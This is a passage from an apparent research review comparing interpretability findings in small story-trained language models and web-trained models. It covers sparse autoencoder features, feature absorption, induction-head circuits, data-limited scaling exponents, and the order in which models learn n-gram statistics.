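Finke and colleagues found more direct evidence that the choice of stories affects what a small model learns. They trained two one-layer models with 8 million parameters each, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories. Both used bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear functions together instead of applying a function like ReLU. This let them calculate how strongly one token promotes another from the weights alone.

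Ignoring attention gives a table of about 10 million entries, each linking a current token to a possible next token. Most entries are small, and a long tail of outliers shows which links matter most in the model. Finke and colleagues published a sample of the strongest hundred entries for each model, ranked from 0 (strongest).

| TinyStories model | Rank | SimpleStories model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
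| start of story → "once" | 0 | "anx" → "iety" | 0 |
| "prov" → "ided" | 1 | "ripp" → "led" | 1 |
| "ran" → "to" | 6 | "complet" → "ely" | 12 |
| "œ" → "g" | 27 | "emot" → "ions" | 34 |
| "decided" → "to" | 94 | "want" → "to" | 84 |

Most of the strong links in both models complete a word that the tokenizer has split. The TinyStories model has many more links between whole words, including "once" → "upon" at rank 70. In the SimpleStories sample, the only such link is "want" → "to". Another 6% to 10% of the TinyStories model's outliers involve stray characters such as "œ" and "€", which look like the remains of garbled quotation marks.

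The two models have the same size and design, so the difference most likely comes from the stories. The TinyStories model's strongest weights capture a stock story opening, and encoding errors rank not far below. Both patterns come from the dataset and are of little use for understanding English. More varied prompts and cleaner text reduce the problem.

Both models are story-trained, however, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of training on web text instead of stories. Web-trained models also learn features specific to their corpus. Among the features Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia-160M are one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and one for words common in disclaimers and licensing terms. Nothing in children's stories would lead a model to learn either. Word completions are a better candidate for transfer, but they depend on the tokenizer. The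 table also leaves out attention, so it can't include features that depend on earlier words.

Size affects the features of story-trained models too. Finke and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a story's labels, such as its theme, from a model's activations. The probes were most accurate on a model with 30 million parameters and often only half as accurate on the smallest, which had 1.25 million. On a larger model with random weights, they were still about 40% as accurate as on its trained version. Some of what a probe detects in the smallest model may therefore reflect the story's words more than anything the model learned.

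### Testing SAE methods on both kinds of model

The evidence on methods is better. Standard SAEs are trained to copy activations accurately, so they can waste features on details that the language model never uses. Braun and colleagues therefore trained end-to-end SAEs. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and adjusted the SAE until the final probabilities resembled the original model's. They kept the penalty on active features but dropped the one on reconstruction error.

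A third type of SAE is also trained to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals, so that the model doesn't reach the same answer through different computations. These are the results for three SAEs on GPT2-small with similar effects on its predictions.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
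| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, later layers also matched | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active features as standard SAEs for the same quality of prediction. Braun and colleagues repeated the comparison halfway through TinyStories-1M, an eight-layer story-trained model, and again saw a clear improvement. So the ranking of these two main types holds in models that differ in both size and data.

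But Braun and colleagues ran fewer analyses on TinyStories-1M and trained few SAEs of the third type on it. On GPT2-small, the features of the plain end-to-end SAEs differed a lot between seeds, while those of the third type were stable. They did not report the same check for TinyStories-1M. GPT2-small was also their main subject and TinyStories-1M an extra check, so this isn't a case of using a small model's results to predict a larger model's.

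### Feature absorption in stories and on the web

A failure of SAEs called feature absorption appears in both kinds of model. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues studied it in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In an SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the most similar feature was not active on "Lily", because a feature just for "Lily" was active there instead. Someone looking at the larger SAE might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as female.

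This happens because of the penalty on active features. Suppose the model represents "female" and "Lily" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. On the token "Lily", an SAE with a separate feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The combined feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours it.

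This argument requires only that a specific property always comes with a more general one, as a comma is always a punctuation mark, so it isn't limited to stories. Bussmann and colleagues produced absorption even in artificial data with 20 made-up features and no language. This is a good reason to expect absorption in web-trained models, and researchers had already described it in 2024.

Their remedy is to nest several SAEs inside one another. For Gemma-2-2B, a web-trained model, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The general features can't leave gaps for specialized features to fill, because they also have to reconstruct the activations without them.

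Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma using features for the first letter of a word. With an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for a standard TopK-type SAE. The nested SAE needed one feature per letter on average, while the standard one needed three. The nested SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

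The published results for the story-trained model include examples but no absorption rate, so they don't show whether absorption is more common in one kind of model. The examples are consistent with the results for the web-trained model, since a nested SAE with 25,000 features kept a general feature for female names as well as separate ones for Lily and Sue.

### Typos and active features

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used SAEs to detect out-of-distribution text. They trained a 25-million-parameter model on TinyStories, which contains almost no typos, and then put typos into unseen stories. When every word had a typo, the number of different features active in a middle layer rose by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in exam questions also increased the number of active features. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had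 a typo.

The story-trained experiment is cleaner because its model reads one character at a time, so replacing a letter doesn't change the number of tokens. Llama's tokenizer often splits a misspelled word into more pieces, and extra tokens can activate extra features even if the model handles each of them normally. But the story model's SAE was trained on the same clean stories, so some of the additional features may appear because the SAE represents misspelled text poorly, not because the model does. The agreement between the two models is encouraging, but the increase may have a different cause in each.

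### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Another family of methods divides up a model's parameters instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested one such method on toy models, where the true mechanisms are known, and on models slightly larger than an earlier method could handle. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a method of this kind to a small language model and reported that it also works on attention layers, where its components usually span several heads.

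This is progress from toy problems to real text, but it isn't evidence that a decomposition developed on stories also works on a web-trained model. A direct test would have to apply the same version of the method to a story-trained model and a web-trained one.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic provided the best-known case of a feature-finding method that still worked on a much larger model. In 2023 its researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, and in 2024 they did the same for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to Lan and colleagues, the features in Claude formed neighbourhoods of related concepts, such as biology and conflict, with clusters for particular diseases inside a larger one for disease.

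The one-layer model was trained on broad text, not stories, so the two models in this case differ in size but not in having broad training data. The case shows that a method developed on a very small model can work on a very large one. It leaves open whether the large model has the small one's features and whether the method would have developed in the same way on stories.

Some of the method's problems also appear in larger models. The 2023 study reported feature splitting, where a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones, and Gemma's three features per letter are an example in a much larger model. Bussmann and colleagues report that larger SAEs reconstruct activations better but often do worse on practical tasks, such as isolating a single concept so that researchers can remove it. Nested SAEs improved or held steady with size on almost all of these measures, so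 at least part of the problem seems fixable.

Later work has mostly lowered expectations that SAEs can list every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose found that every run misses interpretable features that other runs find. Some researchers had hoped for a complete list because it might let them check that a model will never lie, and such a check is unreliable if any features are missing. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a list of the features that the model truly uses.

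An incomplete SAE can still be useful. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its features on error-filled speech transcripts resembled those on clean text, and its accuracy at answering questions about the transcripts rose from 49% to 58%. But accuracy on the clean text rose almost as much, from 60% to 68%, so most of the benefit may have little to do with transcription errors.

### An experiment that would match the features

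A first comparison between story-trained and web-trained features could use existing language models. According to Finke and colleagues, TinyStories models use GPT-2's tokenizer, so the method of Lan and colleagues should work on TinyStories-33M and GPT2-small. Both models have a width of 768, and their sizes, counting embeddings, differ by less than a factor of two, so the comparison would mostly test the effect of training data. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M for the same paper, but they compared how well the SAEs performed and did not match the features.

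A more careful version would train tiny models on stories and on web text, with the same tokenizer and several seeds of each, and add a larger web-trained model for the size gap. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train SAEs of the same type and size on every model, using the same mixture of stories and web pages.
2. Run new text of both kinds through the models and pair their features by how strongly their activity correlates.
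3. Count the pairs above a threshold chosen in advance, separately for stories and for web pages.
4. Repeat the count for two web-trained models that differ only in their seed, and for a model with random weights.
5. Remove the paired features and check whether the predictions of both models change in the same way.

The main result would be a relative match:

relative match = (M(story, web) − M(random, web)) ÷ (M(web, web) − M(random, web))

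where M is the share of features in the first model that have a partner in the second. Suppose that 22% of story features have a partner in the web-trained model, compared with 42% between two web-trained seeds and 2% for the random model. The relative match is then 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Without the baselines, 22% would look like a near-total failure.

The text used to train the SAEs needs its own control. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a suitable design on an embedding model. It compares SAEs trained with and without Wikipedia text, and uses two random selections of the data as a baseline for how much overlap to expect when the kind of text stays the same.

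Researchers should also measure what share of each model's features have a partner in the other, because the two shares could be very different. A web-trained model was trained on stories among many other things, so it may well have partners for most of a story-trained model's features, such as those for pronouns or the main character's name. Most of the web-trained model's features, such as the one for court citations, would have no partner in the story-trained model. In that case, the story-trained model would be a reasonable place to study the features it has, but a poor guide to how many features a web-trained model needs or how it fits them all in.

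## Do the same circuits form in both kinds of model?

Two models can share most of their features and still combine them in different circuits. Both kinds of model probably form induction heads, the best-understood circuit, but there seems to be no published study of what a story corpus must contain for them to form. For more complicated circuits, there is good evidence that the algorithm can stay the same as web-trained models grow, but very little evidence about how narrowing the training text to stories affects it.

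### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story is about a creature called Zorb, and the tokenizer splits this name into "Z" and "orb". The model has read the six tokens "Z", "orb", "ran", ".", "Then", "Z" and has to predict the seventh. General statistics are no help, because "orb" rarely follows "Z" in English. The model can still get it right in three steps:

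1. At position 2 ("orb"), a previous-token head in an early layer attends to position 1 and copies in the information that the preceding token was "Z".
2. At position 6 (the second "Z"), an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that carries this information, and finds position 2.
3. The induction head copies the token at position 2, "orb", into the prediction.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this circuit needs two attention layers because "orb" and the second "Z" initially share no information, so a single layer has nothing to match. Eldan and Li's one-layer model therefore can't contain the circuit at any realistic width. That fits with the model's poor instruction following, which improved a lot with a second layer. However, other two-layer circuits could also explain the improvement.

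To find induction heads, researchers run a random sequence of L tokens through the model twice in a row and calculate a prefix-matching score for each head:

score = (1/L) × Σ A(i, i − L + 1), summed over i from L + 1 to 2L

Here A(i, j) is the share of the head's attention from token i that goes to token j. For each token in the second copy, the formula measures attention to the token that followed its match in the first copy, so a perfect induction head scores 1.

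*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found a small group of high-scoring heads in a much larger model, OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters. The position of these heads varies between models. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), they form in the last layer of small models without MLPs, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers. In OPT-66B they are in layer 31 and above.

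The three-step account is also too simple, even for small models. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested it on a small model and found that it explained only 35% of the loss, while a slightly more general version explained 89%. The heads also used information that reached them by other paths.

### Pythia circuits from 70 million parameters up

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, varied model size and kept the web data fixed. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. In one task, indirect object identification, the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", not "John". The other tasks were choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a year so that a war ends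 after it began, and making a verb agree with its subject.

For each task, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components mattered. They then took the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a misleading prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

They checked whether the algorithm itself stayed the same only for indirect object identification. It has three stages:

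1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads pick up the repetition of "John".
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct later heads away from "John", the subject.
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

The same stages appeared in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, except that the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. The stages remained stable once the circuit had formed. Pythia-70M never learned the task.

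Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday" and "Friday", lost its role to another head. So a claim about a particular head may not hold after further training of the same model, let alone in a model with a different size or training data. Circuit size also increased with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

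Even heads of the same type can have opposite effects. In the original analysis of this circuit, in GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the probability of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they improve performance.

This is encouraging evidence for transfer across the size gap, but it covers one model family and one fully analysed algorithm, and the smallest model is larger than most story-trained models. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives another reason for caution about tiny models. After interventions on the training data for induction heads, the heads' scores in Pythia-14M mostly moved in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, as if to compensate.

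### What the training text has to contain

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) repeatedly trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters, varying the training text and schedule across runs.

They first asked when induction heads appear. Across 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the onset depended on the batch size B (sequences per training step) and the context size C (tokens per sequence), but not detectably on model size:

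training steps before onset ≈ 574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying by B × C gives the number of tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, but Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads emerge in most models soon after 2 billion. The two papers define emergence differently, which probably explains part of the gap, but the formula still seems safe only as a rough guide.

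Whether the heads form at all depends on repetition in the text, which Aoyama and colleagues describe with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that already occurred earlier in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as an earlier occurrence. In "Tim had a red ball and Tim had a kite", three of the ten words are repeats ("Tim", "had", "a"), so the frequency is 0.3. "Tim" and "had" are followed by the same words as before, but "a" is followed by "kite" instead of "red", so the reliability is two thirds.

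To vary these numbers, they generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC-100, a web corpus, and forced a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models on such text. Induction heads formed only above a boundary that was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a reliability of 0.1, heads never formed, no matter how many tokens were repeats.

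But this boundary doesn't hold in ordinary web text. The table uses their measurements for 64-token contexts with GPT-2's tokenizer. The last column applies their formula to each frequency.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

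CC-100 is far below the boundary, yet models trained on it with 64-token contexts form induction heads. This is probably because the artificial text applied the same repetition rate to every token, whereas in real text an average of 0.07 can include a minority of words, such as names, whose repeats are very reliable. The boundary therefore shows that repetition matters, but it can't be used to determine whether a natural corpus will produce induction heads.

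A separate experiment used real text and kept the batch and context sizes fixed. Passages with fewer repeated pairs led to weaker induction heads that developed more slowly, but the point at which the heads began to form did not change significantly. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

The architecture makes induction heads possible, but how many form also depends on the training objective. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compares ordinary training with HAPAX, a scheme meant to discourage copying. The ordinary model had 12 heads out of 128 with prefix-matching scores above 80%, and the HAPAX models had one.

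### Burstiness and rare items

If a model can predict a repeated pair from general statistics, it doesn't need an induction head. For example, "upon" is likely after "once" even if the phrase hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt. Researchers call this in-weights learning, because the knowledge is in the parameters, and contrast it with in-context learning, which uses information from the prompt.

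According to Aoyama and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied which data favours in-context learning and which favours in-weights learning. Their models saw a series of labelled images and had to label a new one. In-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse when similar items appeared in clusters (burstiness), when images within a class varied more, and when an item's class could change. Only a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, gave good results for both.

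Aoyama and colleagues found a similar result for text. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the artificial vocabulary was Zipfian and its words fell into categories. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, neither property was necessary.

### What this predicts for stories

Nobody seems to have tested these conditions on a story corpus, so what follows is inference. Stories should have a high frequency, because they use few words and keep returning to the same characters. In one TinyStories training story, about a dog that attacks a snowman, 27 of the first 64 tokens are repeats, a frequency of 0.42. This counts each word and punctuation mark as a token and ignores capitalization. Five of the 27 continue with a repeated pair, a reliability of 0.19. The frequency is twice FineWeb's and the reliability is slightly higher,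 but these figures are rough because one passage is a tiny sample and GPT-2's tokenizer would count somewhat differently.

But three of the five repeated pairs come from one phrase, "Sara and Ben are". The other two are "a big" and a full stop followed by "they", which a model could predict fairly well without looking back. Copying is most useful for rare words, such as the name Zorb, whose pieces reliably recur together. TinyStories has fewer rare words than the web, and many of its characters have common names such as Lily.

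Story-trained models with at least two layers should form induction heads, but the heads may be weaker than in web-trained models or work mainly on names. In both corpora, the heads would still be unreliable after the word "the". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "the" can precede many different nouns in one text, so copying whatever followed it last time is often wrong.

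A model trained on TinyStories with 64 sequences of 256 tokens per step should also begin to form induction heads early, after about 4,000 steps. That is 65 million tokens, or a seventh of one pass through the corpus. Trott found that previous-token heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in every size of Pythia, but all those models had the same batch and context sizes, so there is little reason to expect the same number in a model trained on TinyStories.

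### Circuits found in story-trained models

The local and semantic attention heads that Eldan and Li described in 2023 belong to a one-layer model, so they can't be induction heads, which need at least two layers. In one head, the word "the" in "the park" attended to "banana", but the model still wrote "park", so other heads or the MLP must have outweighed whatever that head contributed. This suggests caution about inferring a head's function from its attention.

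*Self-Ablating Transformers* comes closer to a comparison, because it looks for the indirect-object circuit in a TinyStories model with about 3 million parameters. An automatic search removed connections that had little effect on the task and left 79. The paper is mainly about a training method that lets only a few components in each layer be active. Models trained this way had circuits of 30 to 70 connections, but their perplexity was higher, at 6.5 to 7.0 instead of 5.7.

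The number of connections doesn't show which algorithm they implement, so it can't establish that this is a small version of the Pythia circuit. The search also returns the connections that influence a model's answer even if the model is bad at the task, and Pythia-70M, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, failed it. The count of 79 connections isn't comparable with the size of a circuit in a web-trained model either, because changing the training method alone more than halved the count at almost the same model size and on the same data.

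*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides the most readable circuits so far. Its main model has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP neurons, of which only the eight most active can fire on any token. This forces neurons to specialize. Given descriptions of the neurons, GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted whether they would fire 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

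One of their prompts is about a hungry Jack who "went looking for something to", and the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They measured how well a set of neurons explains this:

faithfulness = P(eat) with all other neurons off ÷ P(eat) in the full model

completeness = P(eat) with only these neurons off ÷ P(eat) in the full model

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0. A circuit of eleven neurons scored 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.2 on completeness. Some of these neurons respond to words such as "for" and "something", and others respond to hunger or to named characters. Neurons in later layers make the model more likely to predict "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness of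 0.95, with a median of 12.

This is strong evidence that the hunger neuron helps cause the prediction. It is weaker evidence about web-trained models, which differ in size and training data and have dense MLPs. The test also used only easy prompts, where the model gave the target word a probability of at least 0.8. The circuits consist only of neurons, with attention left in place, so they don't show how information about Jack's hunger moved to the end of the sentence.

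Korznikov and colleagues report that the neurons capture surface syntax, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that one fires at the moral lesson that ends a story. They say a model of this scale cannot represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. *Self-Ablating Transformers* attributes this limit to the simplicity of the corpus instead. Neither group trained a matching model on web text, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

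### Do shared statistics produce shared circuits?

A natural hypothesis is that circuits form in both kinds of model if they serve patterns common to both corpora, while circuits for rare, long-range or many-domain patterns need broad data. Induction heads fit the first part, since repetition occurs in almost any text. Concept induction heads, found in large web-trained models, fit the second. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes them from ordinary induction heads, which copy tokens exactly. Concept induction heads copy meanings and matter for translation, which would not help a model predict a corpus of English stories.

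Long-range copying is a less clear case. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes two induction heads in the same model, one that works even when only one token matches and one that needs a match of two or more. Stories may well contain enough repeated phrases for both kinds to form.

The hypothesis also has a weakness, which is that models can learn different algorithms from the same pattern. Verbs agree with their subjects in both corpora, for example, but Paraskeva and colleagues' story-trained models seem to have learned to match the verb to the nearest noun. The Pythia tasks are a good test because stories support some of them more than others. These predictions are again inferences.

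| Task | Support in TinyStories | Expected in a story-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun that fits a name | Constant | A similar circuit |
| Indirect object | Common, since characters often give each other things | A similar circuit, perhaps with fewer parts |
| Verb agreement past a distracting noun | Rare | A nearest-noun shortcut |
| A later year | Almost none | No working circuit |

To test the table, researchers would train models of the same size on stories and on an equal amount of web text, with several seeds of each. They would have to remove the relevant heads and measure the damage, because attention patterns alone can mislead. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that a measure combining prefix matching with what the head copies was better at identifying the training examples that promote induction than one based on prefix matching alone.

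The first half of the hypothesis would be doubtful if only the web-trained models reliably formed the pronoun circuit, or if the two kinds of model succeeded using different algorithms. A story-trained model that could complete years correctly without having seen any would count against the second half. If the tiny web-trained model also failed at years, the comparison would be uninformative, because the models' small size could be the cause.

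A circuit probably doesn't need broad data to form. Aoyama and colleagues' models formed induction heads on meaningless text with the right pattern of repetition, so a circuit may need only enough examples of the structure it handles. Adding a few million sentences about wars and dates to TinyStories would test this. If the year circuit then formed, a narrow corpus with the right contents would be enough to study it.

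## Do loss curves and the order of learning match?

More training text helps both kinds of model in broadly the same way, as expected if a circuit forms once the text contains enough examples of the structure it handles. As the data grows, the loss falls along similarly shaped curves on stories and on other text, and models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. The curves' parameters differ, but some of the differences come from how researchers trained the models and fitted the curves rather than from the text.

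### Deriving a scaling law from text statistics

A data-limited scaling law describes how the loss falls when text is the only thing in short supply. Researchers use a model so large that extra parameters wouldn't help, and vary the number of distinct training tokens, P. The loss then roughly follows

L(P) = E + B × P^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which no amount of data can remove because most texts could continue in several ways. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as data increases. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as much data halves the reducible loss.

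Cagnetta and colleagues derived α from two statistics of the text. Their idea is that a model with little data can use only the last few tokens, because the influence of more distant ones is too faint to detect. The derivation has five steps:

1. Measure how strongly tokens depend on each other at a distance of n. For every pair of tokens, such as "Lily" and "she", compare how often the second appears n places after the first with how often it would by chance. The strength C(n) of the clearest pattern in this table falls with distance, roughly as n^(−β).
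2. A sample of P tokens gives only an estimate of C(n), with a random error proportional to 1/√P. The pattern is detectable when n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), leaving out constants.
3. Solving for n gives the longest usable context, n*, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).
4. The next-token entropy H(n) falls towards its floor as the context gets longer, so that H(n) − E is proportional to n^(−γ).
5. Assume that the model makes nearly perfect use of every token within the usable context. Its loss is then about H(n*), so the reducible loss is proportional to (P^(1/(2β)))^(−γ), which equals P^(−γ/(2β)).

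The predicted exponent is therefore α = γ/(2β). A model needs more data to use longer contexts when β is larger, and it benefits more from them when γ is larger.

Step 5 is the least certain, because a model might detect that a distant token matters long before it learns to use that token well. The loss would then fall more slowly than predicted, as Cagnetta and colleagues expect for shallow networks and n-gram models. They checked the assumption for a transformer trained on TinyStories, using contexts of up to 12 tokens. At each context length, the loss approached its minimum for that length faster than the overall loss was predicted to fall, as the theory requires.

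The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide if each loss is multiplied by n^γ and each P is divided by n^(2β). The rescaled curves matched quite well on both TinyStories and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The main exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up better with a β of about 0.65 than with the measured 0.88.

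### The exponents for stories and Wikipedia

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| β, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, decay of entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| α fitted to the first five points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| α fitted to the first eight points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

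According to step 4, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much usable context, which is 8.4 times as much for stories and 13.7 times as much for Wikipedia. Making that context usable takes about 42 times as much data for stories (8.4^(2 × 0.88)) and about 137 times as much for Wikipedia (13.7^(2 × 0.94)).

Most of this difference comes from γ. The two values of β are indistinguishable given their errors, so a longer context seems to require about the same amount of data in either corpus. But the same proportional increase in context reduces the remaining gap more in a story.

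The predicted exponents differ by 0.044, about 1.6 times the combined standard error, so the evidence for a difference is weak. Moving each exponent by one standard error gives a range of 33 to 56 times as much data for stories and 65 to 394 times for Wikipedia. The central estimate of γ for Wikipedia is also based on only three context lengths, because the losses at longer ones had not yet settled.

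The exponents fitted directly to the loss curves separate the corpora better. Their 95% intervals don't overlap when the fits use the first five to eight points of each curve. But when the fit for stories uses all 12 of its points, its interval drops to 0.149–0.175 and overlaps with the one for Wikipedia.

WikiText-103 is also a poor substitute for the web because it comes from a single source and has only about 100 million words. Even with the largest datasets in these experiments, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences at most. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. Still, the experiment is a fairly clean test of a change in data, because they checked that larger models did not do better.

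### Short contexts first

The theory implies that models learn short-range dependencies before long-range ones, because the data needed to detect a dependency between tokens n apart grows as n^(2β). In stories, a dependency seven tokens back should take about 31 times as much data to detect as one between neighbouring tokens. In Wikipedia, it should take about 39 times as much.

Nguyen observed a similar order within a single training run. During four passes over TinyStories, Nguyen repeatedly measured how far a 160-million-parameter model's predictions were from those of the closest counting rule, separately for rules with up to one token of context, up to two, and so on up to seven. The model's predictions first moved closer to the rules of every length, then away from those with four or fewer tokens while still getting closer to those with six or seven. The closest rules also became better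 at predicting the true next token, so the model wasn't just swapping simple rules for complicated ones.

Nguyen did not repeat this part of the study on Wikipedia, but did repeat a test of which predictions were consistent across five models trained on the same text in different orders. Consistent predictions tended to be close to some counting rule, even when the context was rare in the training text. This held for seven-token contexts from TinyStories and six-token contexts from Wikipedia.

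In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied the order of learning in web-trained models, using 1,418 copies saved at different points in training. The models included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, and several smaller ones trained on another web corpus, OpenWebText. For tens of thousands of words in sentences that none of the models had seen, they compared each model's probabilities with those of n-gram models built from its own training data.

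The correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by those for runs of two, three, four and five words. This order held at every size and on both corpora, and also in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that aren't transformers. When three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) studied the order of learning by testing Pythia models on text generated by n-gram models. A model that has just learned which tokens tend to follow each other should do well on text from a bigram model, then get worse as it learns to use structure that such text lacks. Michaelov and colleagues report that these results agree with their own for single tokens and pairs. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already found that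 the predictions of four language models first approached raw word frequencies and later moved away from them.

Model size has a similar effect on both kinds of text. Larger web-trained models end up further from short n-grams than smaller ones do. In Nguyen's single-pass runs, as model size increased from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the final distance from the best one-token rule rose from 0.69 to 0.72 on stories and from 0.74 to 0.77 on Wikipedia. Both increases are small and were measured on small test sets.

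The main gap in this evidence is that Nguyen's model is much larger than most story-trained models. A story-trained model of typical size probably learns in the same order, because Pythia-14M did so on web text, but this still needs to be tested.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. Their transformers, trained on a synthetic grammar, learned the most abstract global statistics first and more local dependencies later. The models overgeneralized from the start and gradually corrected this. The two results may be compatible. Word frequencies are also a global property of a corpus, and a model that relies on them overgeneralizes because it ignores the previous word. But if what the models learned early was about grammatical categories, n-gram comparisons could miss it, because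 they track particular words.

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models learn grammatical phenomena in a stable order across architectures, sizes and training sets, so the order in a new model can be predicted from another model with similar average accuracy. Story-trained models might follow the same order but stop early, which would fit the early plateau in their grammar scores. Or they might learn in a different order, since their strengths in grammar differ from those of models trained on BabyLM. Comparing checkpoints of both kinds of model at equal average accuracy would test which is right.

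### What repeated passes change

TinyStories is so small that most models trained on it see each story several times, whereas a web corpus can supply new text for much longer. Some repetition is useful. Nguyen's 160-million-parameter model had a lower loss after four passes, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model began to overfit after about four. Its loss on new stories rose while its loss on the training stories kept falling.

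Nguyen tested what the larger model was getting worse at by showing it only the last few tokens of each context. With two to seven tokens, the losses on training stories and new stories stayed close, and eventually both rose. The model was therefore getting worse at predicting from short contexts, even in stories it had seen many times. Nguyen's explanation is that the model was using its capacity to memorize whole stories at the expense of patterns that apply to many of them.

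This suggests a way to detect overfitting without holding back any stories for testing. Researchers can regularly test a model on snippets of its training text and stop training when the loss on them starts to rise. Nguyen demonstrated this only on TinyStories.

Overfitting is easy to confuse with the normal order of learning because in both cases the model moves away from short-context statistics. In normal training, a model with the whole story available predicts better than a short rule would, whereas an overfitting model gets worse when only the short context is available. Researchers who compare late stages of training across corpora should check which is happening, or they might mistake memorized stories for long-range competence.

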